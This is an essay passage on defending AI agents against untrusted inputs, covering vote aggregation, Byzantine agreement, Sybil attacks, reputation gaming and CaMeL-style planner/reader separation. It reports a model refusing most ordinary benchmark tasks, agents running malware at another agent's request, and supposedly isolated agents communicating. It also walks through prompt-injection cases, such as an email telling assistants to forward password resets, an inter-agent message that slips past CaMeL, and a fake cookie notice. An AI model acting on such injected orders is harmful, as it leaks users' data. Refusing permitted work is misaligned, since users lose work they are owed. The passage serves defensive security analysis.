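independent sources. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts from GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found an average correlation of 0.77. Three such models are worth about 1.2 independent ones, and even a thousand would be worth only 1.3. The same paper gives 0.1 to 0.3 as typical for human forecasters. At 0.2, three people are worth 2.1 independent ones. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) found similarly high correlations for rough numerical estimates. In two of its four data sets, averaging 14 or 15 models didn't reduce their bias at all, although independent errors would have shrunk it almost fourfold.

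These studies measured honest mistakes. Jain and colleagues' replays suggest that attacks may transfer between models less easily, but an attacker who knows which models a company uses can search for an attack that works on all of them. Running agents separately doesn't guarantee independence either. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in August 2026 that agents meant to be isolated had been communicating with one another.

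### Majority or unanimity

A company with three scanners must also choose how to combine their verdicts, and the best rule for handling honest mistakes can be the wrong one against an opponent. The table shows the average gain per package the agent considers, ignoring scanner fees and assuming that honest scanners err independently and captured ones always return "safe".

| The agent installs the package if | No scanner captured | One captured | Two captured |
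|---|---|---|---|
| At least two scanners say "safe" | $19.60 | $15.77 | −$180.20 |
| All three say "safe" | $16.98 | $17.85 | $16.81 |

Majority voting does better than unanimity when all the scanners are honest, because a single false alarm doesn't block a safe package. But if two scanners are captured, the agent installs everything. Unanimity still works as long as one scanner is honest. It even does slightly better once one scanner is captured, because that scanner no longer raises false alarms. However, one hostile scanner can block every installation by always returning "unsafe".

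### Agreement among participants that may lie

Sometimes several systems have to reach the same decision, and a hostile participant can tell them different things. Computer scientists call a component Byzantine if it may behave in any way, including lying. In *Reaching Agreement in the Presence of Faults* (1980), Pease, Shostak and Lamport showed that one Byzantine processor can defeat any traditional three-processor method. Engineers had generally assumed that three processors could cope with one faulty member.

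Dwork, Lynch and Stockmeyer (1988), in *Consensus in the Presence of Partial Synchrony*, worked out how large a group has to be to reach agreement when message delays are only partly predictable. Either delays have an unknown limit, or a known limit applies only after an unknown time. To tolerate *f* members that stop, the group needs at least 2*f* + 1 members. To tolerate *f* members that behave arbitrarily, it needs at least 3*f* + 1. Under these conditions, digital signatures don't reduce the second number.

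Suppose a company's servers record which version of a package, 1 or 2, its agents may install. One server may fail, so *f* is 1. That server might never answer, so the others must be able to decide without it. With three servers, any two must be enough to decide.

A two-out-of-three vote works if the bad server can only stop. Any two pairs of servers share at least one member, and that member won't back two different versions. But if server C is hostile and messages between A and B are late, C can tell A that it backs version 1 and tell B that it backs version 2. A and C then form a pair for version 1, and B and C form a pair for version 2, so the two honest servers accept different versions.

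With a fourth server, D, the group can require three of the four to agree. Any two sets of three share at least two servers. At most one of those shared servers can be hostile, so the group could reach opposite decisions only if an honest server backed both.

In general, two groups of *n* − *f* members share at least *n* − 2*f* members. If faulty members only stop responding, an overlap of one is enough, which gives *n* ≥ 2*f* + 1. If they may lie, the overlap has to be larger than *f*, which gives *n* ≥ 3*f* + 1. Castro and Liskov built a file system on this principle that was only 3% slower than the standard one (*Practical Byzantine Fault Tolerance*, 1999).

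The theorem is about agreement and doesn't guarantee that the decision is right. Dwork and colleagues require that if all participants start with the same value, the group must choose it. Four servers that have all accepted the same malicious version will therefore agree on it.

The result also assumes that the list of members is fixed, each member is counted once, recipients know who sent each message, and at most *f* members are faulty. Castro and Liskov point out that keeping failures independent under attack requires precautions, such as giving each server different software, a different password and a different administrator. If one person manages all four servers, somebody who steals that person's passwords controls all of them.

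### One attacker with many names

An attacker who can add sources can break any rule that relies on counting them. Douceur's *The Sybil Attack* (2002) named this attack and showed that, without a central authority to vouch for identities, it is always possible except under unrealistic assumptions.

Requiring every newcomer to prove that it has its own computer, for instance by solving a difficult puzzle, doesn't reliably stop an attacker from posing as many participants. Douceur proved that an attacker with a thousand times the resources of the weakest honest participant can pass as a thousand participants. If the tests take place at different times, the attacker can reuse the same computer for each and pass as any number. Letting existing members vouch for newcomers doesn't help much either. If admission requires three members vouching, an attacker with three accepted identities can admit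 as many more as it likes.

Under the 3*f* + 1 rule, a group with 100 honest members can tolerate up to 49 fake ones. A 50th removes the guarantee, and 101 fake members would win a majority vote.

An AI system can maintain many believable identities with little effort. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. It had more than 1.5 million agents, but security researchers could identify only around 17,000 people behind them, or about 88 agents per person. Running many agents isn't an attack in itself, but if 88 agents on such a site recommend a package, they may represent only one person's opinion.

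### What an identity would establish

Several current proposals would make AI agents easier to identify or hold to account. Each answers a different question:

| Proposal | What it would establish | What it would leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Web certificate | Which internet domain the agent is dealing with | How whoever runs the domain will behave |
| Decentralised identifier, a web standard | That the holder of the same key sent this message and earlier ones | How many other identifiers the holder has |
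| One certificate for each person or company | That two agents have different principals | Whether the principals are honest or working together |
| Public registry of agents | A lasting name, with ratings attached | Whether the agent works, and who rated it |
| Attestation by secure hardware | That a particular program produced a result | Whether that program is safe or suitable |
| Deposit that the owner can forfeit | That proven misconduct would cost somebody money | Whether the misconduct would bring in more |

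An attacker could vote a hundred times unless each principal were limited to one certificate. *A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack* explains that the authority issuing certificates would have to ensure nobody gets a second one, which in practice requires manual or in-person checks, and cancel any that are lost or stolen. Even a valid certificate doesn't protect against an honest agent that an attacker has taken over. As Shi and colleagues point out, a compromised agent keeps its permissions after its beliefs or intentions have been corrupted.

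In *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026) studied ERC-8004, a standard launched in January 2026 that lets anyone list an AI agent in a registry on a public blockchain and lets others rate it. By mid-May, the three blockchains in the study had more than 170,000 registrations. Only 3% to 15% of them, depending on the blockchain, had a valid description that named at least one service. The rest may include names reserved for later use, but the number of registrations is a poor guide to the number of working agents.

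### Reputation

A source's reputation is what others expect of it because of its recorded past behaviour. A reputation can be useful even if nobody knows the source's real name, as long as the record belongs to one source and the people who wrote it had actually dealt with that source.

Most of the record on ERC-8004 fails the second condition. The system blocks an agent's owner from rating it, but the owner can get around this by using a new account. Xiong and colleagues found that at least 98.7% of ratings on each blockchain had neither proof of payment nor a link to a completed task. One perfect rating was enough to lift the typical agent's average above 90 out of 100, and posting it cost between $0.0027 and $0.055. The system also accepted numbers far outside the normal range, so a single rating of about −155,000 could have reduced the average of the most-rated agent, which had 1,552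 ratings, from 99.9 to zero.

Xiong and colleagues traced which accounts had received their first money from the same source and flagged 59% to 91% of reviewers as probably coordinated. A shared source is only indirect evidence of coordination, because a company may fund accounts for many separate customers. There was also little to steal, since the typical agent on the cheapest blockchain had received $0.70 in payments. The researchers recommend using the median instead of the average, requiring evidence that the reviewer dealt with the agent, and limiting the influence of each group of linked accounts.

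### The last betrayal

Even a perfectly accurate record has a serious weakness, because a source can behave well until a single betrayal is worth more to it than its reputation.

Suppose a scanner's owner earns $1,000 a month from honest work and expects to stay in business for another 100 months. Ignoring interest, the scanner's reputation is worth $100,000. If approving one malicious package would bring in $20,000 and end the business, the owner does better by staying honest. But if the scanner's good record attracts more customers, so that ten companies install whatever it approves, the same false verdict could bring in $200,000, which is more than the owner would earn by staying honest.

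The owner may also be able to start again under another name. Let *G* be the gain from betrayal, *V* the value of the future business, and *R* the cost of building an equally good name from nothing. Honesty pays only if

$$G < \min(V, R)$$

If AI agents can build a new reputation for $5,000 by doing small honest jobs under many names, even the $20,000 betrayal is worthwhile. Cheap AI labour therefore makes reputation a weaker deterrent, even if the agents are no less honest than before and the records are just as accurate. A source that plans to close next month also has little to lose, because *V* is close to zero.

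A longer record won't expose an owner who is waiting for the right moment to deceive. Until then, such an owner gives the same correct verdicts as an honest one, so the record has a likelihood ratio of 1 between the two. The record is still useful evidence against incompetence.

*Trust Between AI Agents* (2026) shows how agents can leave themselves open to betrayal by a partner that has been reliable. In its experiment, agents could use part of a limited budget to check a partner's work. Four of the more capable models checked a reliable partner 60% to 85% less than a partner with no history. They stayed suspicious much longer after two failures close together than after two failures spread apart, so a hostile agent would benefit from spacing out its betrayals. Reducing checks was still reasonable, because the agent that formed trust fastest did best in every scenario with failures. The agent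 that never formed trust did worst, almost always because of penalties for indecision.

One solution is to cap how much money can be lost by trusting an agent's reputation. *AgentValve* (Zhang, Luo and Kate, 2026) treats trust as a budget that each payment reduces. If a company is willing to risk $50 on a peer, and that peer vouches for a thousand other agents, the company's payments through the peer can't exceed $50 in total, however many of the thousand are fake. In tests with up to 10,000 fake identities, the possible loss stayed within the limit.

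*Anduin* (Ramji, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) instead calculates ratings from payments that link a service to buyers whom the customer already trusts. In simulated attacks, manipulating the ratings of 813 buyers cost 20% of everything those buyers had spent. This makes a false reputation more expensive, but the payments in the data averaged only about nine cents, so an attacker might accept the cost to win one large contract.

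### When honest sources leave

If buyers can't tell good sources from bad ones, the good ones may leave the market. George Akerlof's "The Market for 'Lemons'" (1970) explained this with used cars. Buyers who can't recognise a bad car will pay only for average quality. Owners of good cars then refuse to sell, which lowers the average quality and pushes the price down further.

The same could happen to security audits of software. Suppose a real audit costs $60 and is worth $100 to a customer, while a fake report costs $5 to write and is worth nothing. If 70% of auditors are honest and customers can't tell which, a customer will pay up to $70. At that price, an honest auditor makes $10 and a fraud makes $65, so more frauds enter the market. Once fewer than 60% of auditors are honest, customers won't pay the $60 that a real audit costs. The honest auditors leave, and no customer who understands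 the situation will pay anything for the remaining reports. Customers and honest auditors together lose the $40 of value that each real audit would have created.

If AI reduced the cost of a real audit to $20, honest auditors could stay in business as long as at least 20% of auditors were honest. Akerlof also described remedies such as guarantees and brand names, but brand names have the weakness discussed above. It is more reliable for the auditor to provide findings that the customer can check.

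### How agents treat messages from other agents

Experiments suggest that some models obey other agents too readily. *The Dark Side of LLMs* (2025) tested whether agents with access to a computer's command line would run malicious software when another agent asked them to. Every model did. The paper used the same agent design in its tests with users and outside documents, and it attributes the result to implicit trust between agents. Developers have a reason to build in such trust, since an agent that delegates work needs the other to carry it out, but an attacker who compromises one agent can exploit that trust.

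The instructions agents receive about trust also affect how much information they expose. *The Trust Paradox in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) measured how often agents exposed too much information at three levels of trust between them. The rate rose from 5% at the lowest level to 41% at the highest for a GPT model, and from 5% to 71% for Llama-3-8B.

Agents do not always believe other agents over documents. In the overreliance study, agents accepted a sub-agent's false claims less often than they accepted plausible false search results, although the tasks were different. Obeying a request and believing a claim may also depend on different parts of a model's training.

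The evidence on whether one dishonest member can change a group's answer is mixed. In *Can AI Agents Agree?* (2026), Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer gave each agent a random number from 0 to 50. The agents exchanged proposals and reasons for up to 50 rounds and had to agree on a number that an honest agent had started with. No agent had a stake in which number was chosen. Even without an adversary, only 41.6% of 600 runs succeeded. The larger of the two models, Qwen3-14B, succeeded in 75.4% of runs when its instructions didn't mention adversaries. When the instructions mentioned possible adversaries but none were present, the rate fell to 59.1%.

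The researchers then added one to four adversaries to a group of eight honest agents, with 25 runs for each number. The groups succeeded less often, but they mostly failed by running out of time and seldom settled on a bad number. This is weak evidence that a dishonest agent can't steer a group, because the adversaries were told to prevent agreement and had no particular number to promote. In other experiments, attackers did have an answer to promote. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* cites work by Cui and Du in which a minority of agents under an attacker's control used confident arguments to move a debate towards the attacker's answer. Berdoz and colleagues cite another study, in which a single deceptive agent cancelled the benefit of combining several models.

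Conventional software would have done better at part of this task. With one adversary among nine participants, a Byzantine protocol guarantees that the honest ones agree, whereas these agents had to reach agreement through conversation. A developer can let models propose answers and have an ordinary program count the votes. A persuasive message could then still change how the models vote, but not how the votes are counted. The coding agent would lose only $20 of saved work if its advisers never agreed about the package. But if the package is an urgent security update, an attacker's only goal may be to keep them from agreeing.

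## Restricting what an untrusted input can cause

The harm a hostile source can do depends on how likely the agent is to rely on a bad input and how much damage follows if it does. Scanners, proofs and second opinions make the agent less likely to rely on a bad input. A company can also reduce the damage by limiting in advance what an input can cause.

In the package example, suppose the coding agent runs the package in a sandbox, a closed-off environment with no network connection, no passwords and only the files the task needs. If a malicious package could do only $500 of damage there instead of $20,000, the agent could install packages without a scan. One package in 100 is malicious, so the average gain is 0.99 × $20 − 0.01 × $500, or $14.80. That is about twice what the agent gains by relying on a scanner with a 5% chance of being hostile. Installing without a scan would be worthwhile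 as long as a malicious package did less than $1,980 of damage.

A malicious author may know a way out of the sandbox. If each one has a chance *s* of knowing one, the average loss stays below $1,980 only while *s* is under 7.6%. Some packages, such as one that has to send payments, also can't do their job in a sandbox. And if the agent builds the package into software for customers, the damage may happen on their machines, outside the sandbox.

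### The trusted computing base

A system's trusted computing base is the part that has to work correctly for its security to hold. Christodorescu and colleagues describe it as a component or assumption that an attacker can't influence. One of their examples is a processor feature that marks a region of memory as data, so the hardware never runs anything stored there. Even if attackers exploit a bug to write code into that region, the processor won't execute it. Engineers try to keep the trusted base small and predictable so that a fault anywhere else leaves the guarantee intact.

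If an agent's only protection is that its model has learned not to obey instructions from untrusted sources, the model is part of the trusted base. But the same prompt can produce different outputs, nobody can prove that a language model will always follow a policy, and attackers can search for harmless-looking inputs that make it fail. Training a model never to do something therefore gives only a statistical guarantee, and the probability that it holds depends on inputs the attacker chooses. Christodorescu and colleagues think it may be impossible to build provable defences on such a base.

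The alternative is to let conventional software decide which actions go ahead, whatever the model outputs. The Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026), a brief from an industry body of AI developers, calls sandboxes, file permissions and network rules deterministic controls, and calls classifiers that detect attacks probabilistic controls. It recommends combining the two, because deterministic controls alone may make an agent less useful than its owner wants.

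### Three capabilities in one email assistant

Suppose a user asks an email assistant to find the minutes of Tuesday's budget meeting in her inbox and send a summary to her colleague Dana. The inbox also contains a message in which a stranger tells AI assistants to forward any password-reset emails to an outside address. If the assistant opens this message during its search, and its model is susceptible to such instructions, it may forward those emails.

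Willison calls the combination behind this attack the lethal trifecta: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and the ability to communicate externally. The theft fails if the developer removes any one of them:

- The assistant reads only mail from approved senders, so it never sees the stranger's message.
- It can open only a folder of meeting notes, which contains no password resets.
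- It can send mail only to approved recipients, such as Dana.

The guarantee holds only if the removal is complete. A colleague's email can still contain untrusted text, because the colleague may quote a stranger or an attacker may have taken over the account. Willison points out that data can also leave without an email, since loading an image or offering the user a link to click can send stolen information to an attacker's server. According to the Frontier Model Forum, some developers stop agents from automatically fetching web addresses that aren't already publicly indexed, because an attacker can hide stolen data in a made-up address.

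Users can also combine the three capabilities without noticing. Willison describes a tool for GitHub, the code-sharing site, that had all three by itself. It could read public reports that anyone can file, read private code, and publish changes. He advises people who mix tools from different makers to avoid the combination entirely.

This rule is about theft. An assistant that can't send anything to an outsider could still delete the whole inbox on a stranger's orders.

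### Meta's Rule of Two

Meta's Agents Rule of Two, published in October 2025, also covers deletion. It allows an agent at most two of three properties in a session: processing untrustworthy inputs, having access to sensitive systems or private data, and changing anything or communicating externally. If a task needs all three, the agent shouldn't run without supervision, such as a person approving its actions. The email task needs all three, so the assistant would draft the summary and wait for the user to approve it before sending.

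Asking for approval protects the user only if she would notice a bad request. The coding agents that accepted forged facts also asked for approval, but their explanations repeated the forgeries. The Frontier Model Forum warns that approvals people click through without reading can create an illusion of oversight.

The one-session limit can also fail if the agent has a memory. The agent can store an injected order in a session without access to private files, then act on it in a later session that has access. Even two properties can be enough for some kinds of harm. For instance, an agent with no private data that reads strangers' messages and edits a public website could fill the site with false information.

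The number of tasks such rules prevent depends on which capability the developer removes. *Bounded Agents* (2026) tested a related system of enforced permissions with Claude Sonnet 4.6 on AgentDojo. Task completion fell by 8.6 percentage points, even though a simulated human could approve some of the actions that the system would otherwise have blocked.

### Separating the planner from the reader

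Another design lets one agent keep all three capabilities but divides the work between two models. Willison proposed it in 2023, and Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, describe how it works. For the email task, the steps would be:

1. The planner, a model that sees only the user's request and the tool descriptions, writes a plan: find the minutes, have them summarised, send the summary to Dana.
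2. Conventional software runs the search and stores the minutes under a label, without showing them to the planner.
3. The reader, a model with no access to sensitive tools, receives the minutes and returns a summary, which the software also stores under a label.
4. The software sends the summary to Dana.

If the minutes contain an instruction to forward passwords, the reader may follow it, but it can only produce text. It can't add a forwarding step, because the planner finished the plan before the software opened any mail.

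CaMeL, a system that Google DeepMind researchers and colleagues introduced in 2025, turns the plan into a computer program. A special interpreter runs the program, records which sources each value came from, and can check a policy before every tool call. If the user had asked the assistant to send the summary to whoever chaired the meeting, the address would come from the minutes, where an attacker could have planted it. A policy could then block the message or require the user's approval.

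The central guarantee, control-flow integrity, is that untrusted text can't add steps to the plan. It can only influence which of the planner's branches the program takes and what values pass through them. The guarantee assumes that the request and the tool descriptions are trustworthy and that the interpreter works correctly. Peters-Gill and colleagues acknowledge that the current interpreter can wrongly treat a value as trusted when it depends on an untrusted condition.

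Writing the right policies for each task is a separate difficulty. Christodorescu and colleagues give the example of an agent asked to comment on issue 745 of a software project. It should be able to open that issue and write in its comment box, but do nothing else. If the user then asks for a summary of the same issue, the agent needs different permissions. By then it may have read untrusted text, and if a model chooses the new permissions, that text could influence the choice.

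### What the separation costs and prevents

*Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) describes CaMeL as stopping nearly all prompt injections on AgentDojo while keeping task performance comparable. Peters-Gill and colleagues more recently found a larger drop in performance when they ran five models on 112 tasks from AssetOpsBench, in which one agent delegates questions about industrial equipment to four others. When every agent used CaMeL, the completion rate fell by an average of 21.6 percentage points. For the two strongest models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5, it fell by 13.4 points.

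Most of the failures came from committing to a plan too early. If the minutes are in an attachment, an ordinary assistant can open it, but a CaMeL assistant can do so only if the planner anticipated the attachment. The 21.6 points also don't include tasks that a policy would have blocked, because CaMeL ran without any policies. Such blocking can greatly reduce the number of completed tasks, as it did with the strict tracking that stopped every forged fact but more than halved that number.

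The problem is worse for agents that operate a computer by looking at its screen, because the plan has to cover whatever might appear there. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026), planners wrote programs averaging 213 lines with about 40 branches. Roughly half of the code was fallback code that never ran. The agents kept up to 57% of the performance of frontier models on OSWorld, a set of everyday computer tasks.

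To measure the benefit, Peters-Gill and colleagues adapted AgentDojo for groups of agents and ran 949 attack cases per model and setup. The table shows how many attacks succeeded.

| Model | No CaMeL | CaMeL on each agent | Multi-CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0% | 0% |
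| GPT-5.5 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Average | 12.9% | 0.2% | 0% |

The few attacks that got past CaMeL all exploited messages between agents. In a separate demonstration, the user asked a group of three CaMeL agents to send a summary of job applicants to Julie on Slack, a messaging service. The applicant database contained an order to email the data to an outside address. The first agent fetched the data and included the summary in its instructions to the agent that sends messages. That agent's planner treated the whole text, including the order, as its user's request and added the email to its plan. The group violated control-flow integrity even though each agent satisfied it. Peters-Gill and colleagues prove that any hierarchy of two or more agents can fail in this way if one of its tools returns untrusted data and the agents are flexible enough to use one tool's result in a request to another.

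The proposed solution, multi-CaMeL, gives agents separate channels for instructions and data, and its interpreter is designed to reject any instruction that depends on a tool's output. This lowered the task completion rate by a further 3.2 percentage points on average, or 0.85 for the two strongest models. It works for agents in a strict hierarchy, but groups that share a memory or communicate as equals would need additional safeguards.

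### Permitted actions, false facts

An agent that can take only permitted actions can still choose the wrong one because of a false fact. If an attacker changes a figure in the minutes, the reader summarises the false figure and the software sends it to Dana, as the plan specifies. She may then act on it.

In the package example, the planner would write a program that installs the package if the scanner returns "safe". Nothing in the scanner's report could make the agent do anything else, but a hostile scanner could still get the package installed by returning "safe". The company would then lose the same $20,000 as it would without CaMeL.

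Separation helps in such cases if it leaves the source few choices and the worst of them is tolerable. When software reduces a message to *b* bits before acting on it, the source can choose between at most

$$2^{b}$$

outcomes. A verdict of "safe" or "unsafe" is one bit, so the company has two outcomes to examine, and it can make the worse one affordable by installing the package only in a sandbox. An eight-digit account number allows 100 million outcomes, nearly all of which send the money to the wrong place. The company would have to check the number against its own records.

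Foerster and colleagues use the term "branch steering" for an attack that selects a harmful branch of a legitimate plan. In one of their attacks, an advertisement contains a fake cookie notice. Because many websites show cookie notices, planners routinely include a step for closing them, so the agent clicks on the fake one and lands on the attacker's site. The researchers tried comparing the screenshot with the page's code, but an attacker can write the fake notice into the code too. They also tried asking a second model to confirm what the first had seen, but small changes to the advertisement's pixels could make the first model give a location and an explanation that looked right to the second.

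The separation can even make false information harder to notice. In some of the AssetOpsBench tasks, a sub-agent couldn't find data for the requested machine or dates and returned data for similar ones. The main agent's program continued anyway, because the planner had written it before the reply arrived. An ordinary agent could at least have noticed the mismatch.

### The case for better judgement

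The best argument for relying on the model's judgement is that following outside text is often the agent's job, as when a user tells an assistant to do what Dana asks in her email. Christodorescu and colleagues point out that tool documentation works by changing what an agent does, and that an agent summarising one bug report may sensibly decide to read another that the first depends on. Separating such cases from attacks requires understanding who wrote the text and what the user wanted. Good judgement could also catch a false account number, which a rule against extra steps can't.

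Under Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for Claude, instructions in an email or search result count as information, not orders. Claude may still trust some sources more than others, such as a well-established programming tool over a low-quality website. The 2025 versions of OpenAI's Model Spec give tool outputs and quoted text no authority by default, but users and developers can delegate authority to them. Under either set of rules, an assistant should ignore the stranger's order about password resets but should follow Dana's request if the user has told it to.

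Such rules work only to the extent that training makes the model follow them. The results for injected orders are encouraging. GPT-5.5 resisted all 949 attacks without CaMeL, and only 0.2% of single attempts succeeded against Claude Opus 5 in Gray Swan's test.

Models are much worse at rejecting false information. Yang and colleagues gave six models one of three extra instructions and measured both their accuracy when tools returned correct information and how often they adopted false content when tools returned it:

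| Extra instruction | Search: accuracy / adoption | Sub-agent: accuracy / adoption | Code: accuracy / adoption |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.2% / 75.4% | 68.1% / 39.0% | 99.8% / 40.2% |
| Compare results with what you know | 90.9% / 67.6% | 63.7% / 29.3% | 100.0% / 31.2% |
| Verify conflicts with more tool calls | 94.2% / 70.0% | 69.9% / 35.2% | 99.9% / 30.4% |
| Report conflicts to the user | 93.3% / 72.0% | 66.4% / 38.0% | 99.9% / 38.6% |

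The models adopted most of the false search results even when told to verify conflicts, and reliability labels helped about as little. The source named in the label made hardly any difference. The models adopted 72.2% of false results labeled as coming from Reuters and 71.1% of those labeled as coming from the social network X.

Training didn't do much better. The researchers trained three models on pairs of answers, rewarding the answer that didn't adopt a false search result. The largest improvement reduced adoption from 83.1% to 78.4%, and that model also became 1.7 points less accurate when the search results were correct.

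Some evidence suggests that better training could work. In three models, a simple statistical test on the internal activations distinguished correct code outputs from false ones almost perfectly, so the models had information they weren't using. Shifting the activations in the direction the test identified usually made the models adopt fewer false outputs, but it didn't reliably produce right answers. Six models adopted 40.2% of false code outputs when they came from a tool, but only 1.8% when the user supplied them. The setups also differed in other ways, such as whether the model could use tools, but the gap suggests that part of the problem is how models treat tools rather than an inability to spot wrong numbers.

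### Which approach is worth its cost

Supporters of restriction reply that a low attack success rate covers only the attacks tried, and that attackers who adapted to trained defences have usually beaten them. Peters-Gill and colleagues give the same warning about GPT-5.5's perfect score. Willison notes that vendors advertise filters that catch 95% of attacks, which he considers a failing grade in web security. Control-flow integrity, by contrast, doesn't depend on how clever the injected text is.

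A rough calculation shows what the disagreement turns on. Suppose a completed task is worth $20 and a successful attack costs $20,000. If CaMeL reduces completed tasks by 13.4 points, it costs $2.68 per task. If a model without CaMeL falls for 0.2% of attacks, each attack costs $40 on average, so CaMeL is worthwhile only if more than 6.7% of tasks contain an attack. But if an adaptive attacker succeeds half the time, CaMeL is worthwhile if even 1 task in 3,700 contains one. (These figures combine different tests, and assume that CaMeL stops every attack and that the attacker wants the agent to take an extra step.)

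The answer therefore depends mostly on how capable and how common attackers are. Progress in AI doesn't clearly favour either approach, since the stronger models were harder to hijack but also lost fewer tasks when run under CaMeL. A company can also combine the two, for example by letting an assistant use its judgement when it reads and summarises but strictly limiting payments and software installation, where a mistake does far more harm than a lost task.

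### The cost of distrust

An agent can lose more by rejecting good inputs than it saves by rejecting bad ones. In the search experiment, telling models to compare results with their own knowledge cut adoption of false results by 7.8 points, but it also cut accuracy by 3.3 points when results were correct. If both kinds of mistake are equally bad, the instruction helps only when at least 30% of results are false, but that threshold falls to about 4% if believing a false result is ten times as bad.

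Models can also become suspicious of harmless work. Claude Fable 5 refused 52 of the 97 ordinary tasks in the adapted version of AgentDojo. Peters-Gill and colleagues suspect that the model associated the setting with prompt injection, which AgentDojo was built to test. (It completed 69.1% of the tasks without CaMeL, so it can't have refused that many in every setup.)

More evidence about a tool doesn't always settle whether it is safe to use. *ToolGuardian* (Ravindran and Deochake, 2026) tests a system that vets tools before an agent may use them and then authorises each call according to the task. It might allow network access for a weather query, but not after the agent has read private files. In a test on 16 tools, half of them malicious, the system classified 88% correctly using the tools' descriptions, records of their system calls and trial runs. Adding source-code analysis exposed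 more dangerous behaviour but also led the system to block more harmless tools. A company that added this analysis when vetting packages would catch more malicious ones, but would also more often write its own code when it could have safely installed a package.

Checks also take time. If each approval takes a person one minute, at $1 a minute, then 20,000 approvals cost as much as one malicious package and must prevent at least one such loss to pay for themselves. People who approve hundreds of requests in a row may also stop reading them.

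Attackers can also exploit a system's distrust by provoking a refusal. Suppose an email filter discards any message that seems to contain an injected instruction. Somebody who wants a supplier's invoice to go unpaid only has to get a suspicious line into the email thread. This is much easier than a normal attack because the attacker wants the filter to catch the line, and making the filter more sensitive makes it easier still. Similarly, a rival could get a software package rejected by contributing a comment that triggers scanners, or a criminal could try to block a security update that would fix the vulnerability they are exploiting.

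Separating the planner from the reader helps here because this separation doesn't depend on recognising attacks. The suspicious line would go to the reader with the rest of the thread, and the task would continue. A filter could also remove only the suspicious passage instead of the whole message, and notify the user of what it removed.

### Isolation

The most extreme restriction is to accept no outside input. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), an essay from the research nonprofit FAR.AI, considers training a powerful AI system on a network with no outside connection, to protect it from attackers while it is still easy to exploit. The essay notes that this might be impractical if the system has to interact with the world to learn. Isolation also can't protect a second AI system that supervises the first, because the supervisor has to examine the first system.

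People could isolate themselves too, if they feared that hostile AI systems would manipulate their values. They would have to avoid other people as well as AI systems, since a friend might repeat an argument that an AI system had designed. This would block manipulation, but it would also harm their moral development, because people correct their moral mistakes partly by hearing arguments they hadn't thought of. Isolation might seem harmless to people who are certain of their values, but anyone who suspects they may be wrong would lose a way of finding out.

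An AI assistant that let in only honest arguments would avoid this drawback, but it may be hard to build because there is no agreed test for distinguishing manipulation from a good argument that changes someone's mind. An attacker's system doesn't need such a test, since it can learn from whether its target's opinion changed.

One reply is that people can reason carefully as well as react. They can notice when a question is unfamiliar, take their time, and discuss it with people they trust. This is a real protection, although careful reasoning often goes wrong in the same direction as intuition, especially when people want a conclusion to be true. Another reply is that isolation can be partial. For instance, someone could wait a few months before acting on a new moral conviction. Most of the effect in the UK persuasion experiments had faded by a follow-up months later. But participants had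 only one short conversation, and a system that kept in touch throughout the delay might sustain the effect.

How much isolation people and AI systems will need depends on whether capable AI systems remain exploitable. The FAR.AI essay counts the problem as solved once attackers can't practically exploit AI systems to cause a catastrophe, even if smaller tricks still work. It gives a 20% chance that this happens before AI transforms society, 45% afterwards, and 35% that it never does. These are subjective estimates from March 2023, when models were much easier to hijack than the best ones are now.

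The essay is pessimistic mainly because skill doesn't guarantee robustness. KataGo plays Go better than any human, but researchers used less than 14% of the computing power it took to train KataGo to train an opponent that beat it in 97% of games. A later version of the opponent won 76% of games even when KataGo examined 10 million positions per move, far more than it needs for superhuman play.

If nobody solves the problem, according to the essay, the owners of AI systems will probably look for other ways to protect themselves. They might deter attacks by threatening to retaliate, which is risky when nobody can tell who attacked. They might agree not to attack one another, perhaps by modifying their systems to be incapable of it, but others would find this hard to verify. Or one system might become strong enough to defend itself against all the rest, which would concentrate power dangerously.

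Defenders of AI systems might still find a method that is hard to discover but then very hard to break, and advanced AI could help them look for it. In cryptography, codebreakers kept defeating new ciphers for centuries, but the encryption standard that the US government adopted in 2001 has withstood intense scrutiny. Perfect robustness is already possible in narrow tasks. For example, even the most capable opponent cannot beat a simple program that plays noughts and crosses perfectly.
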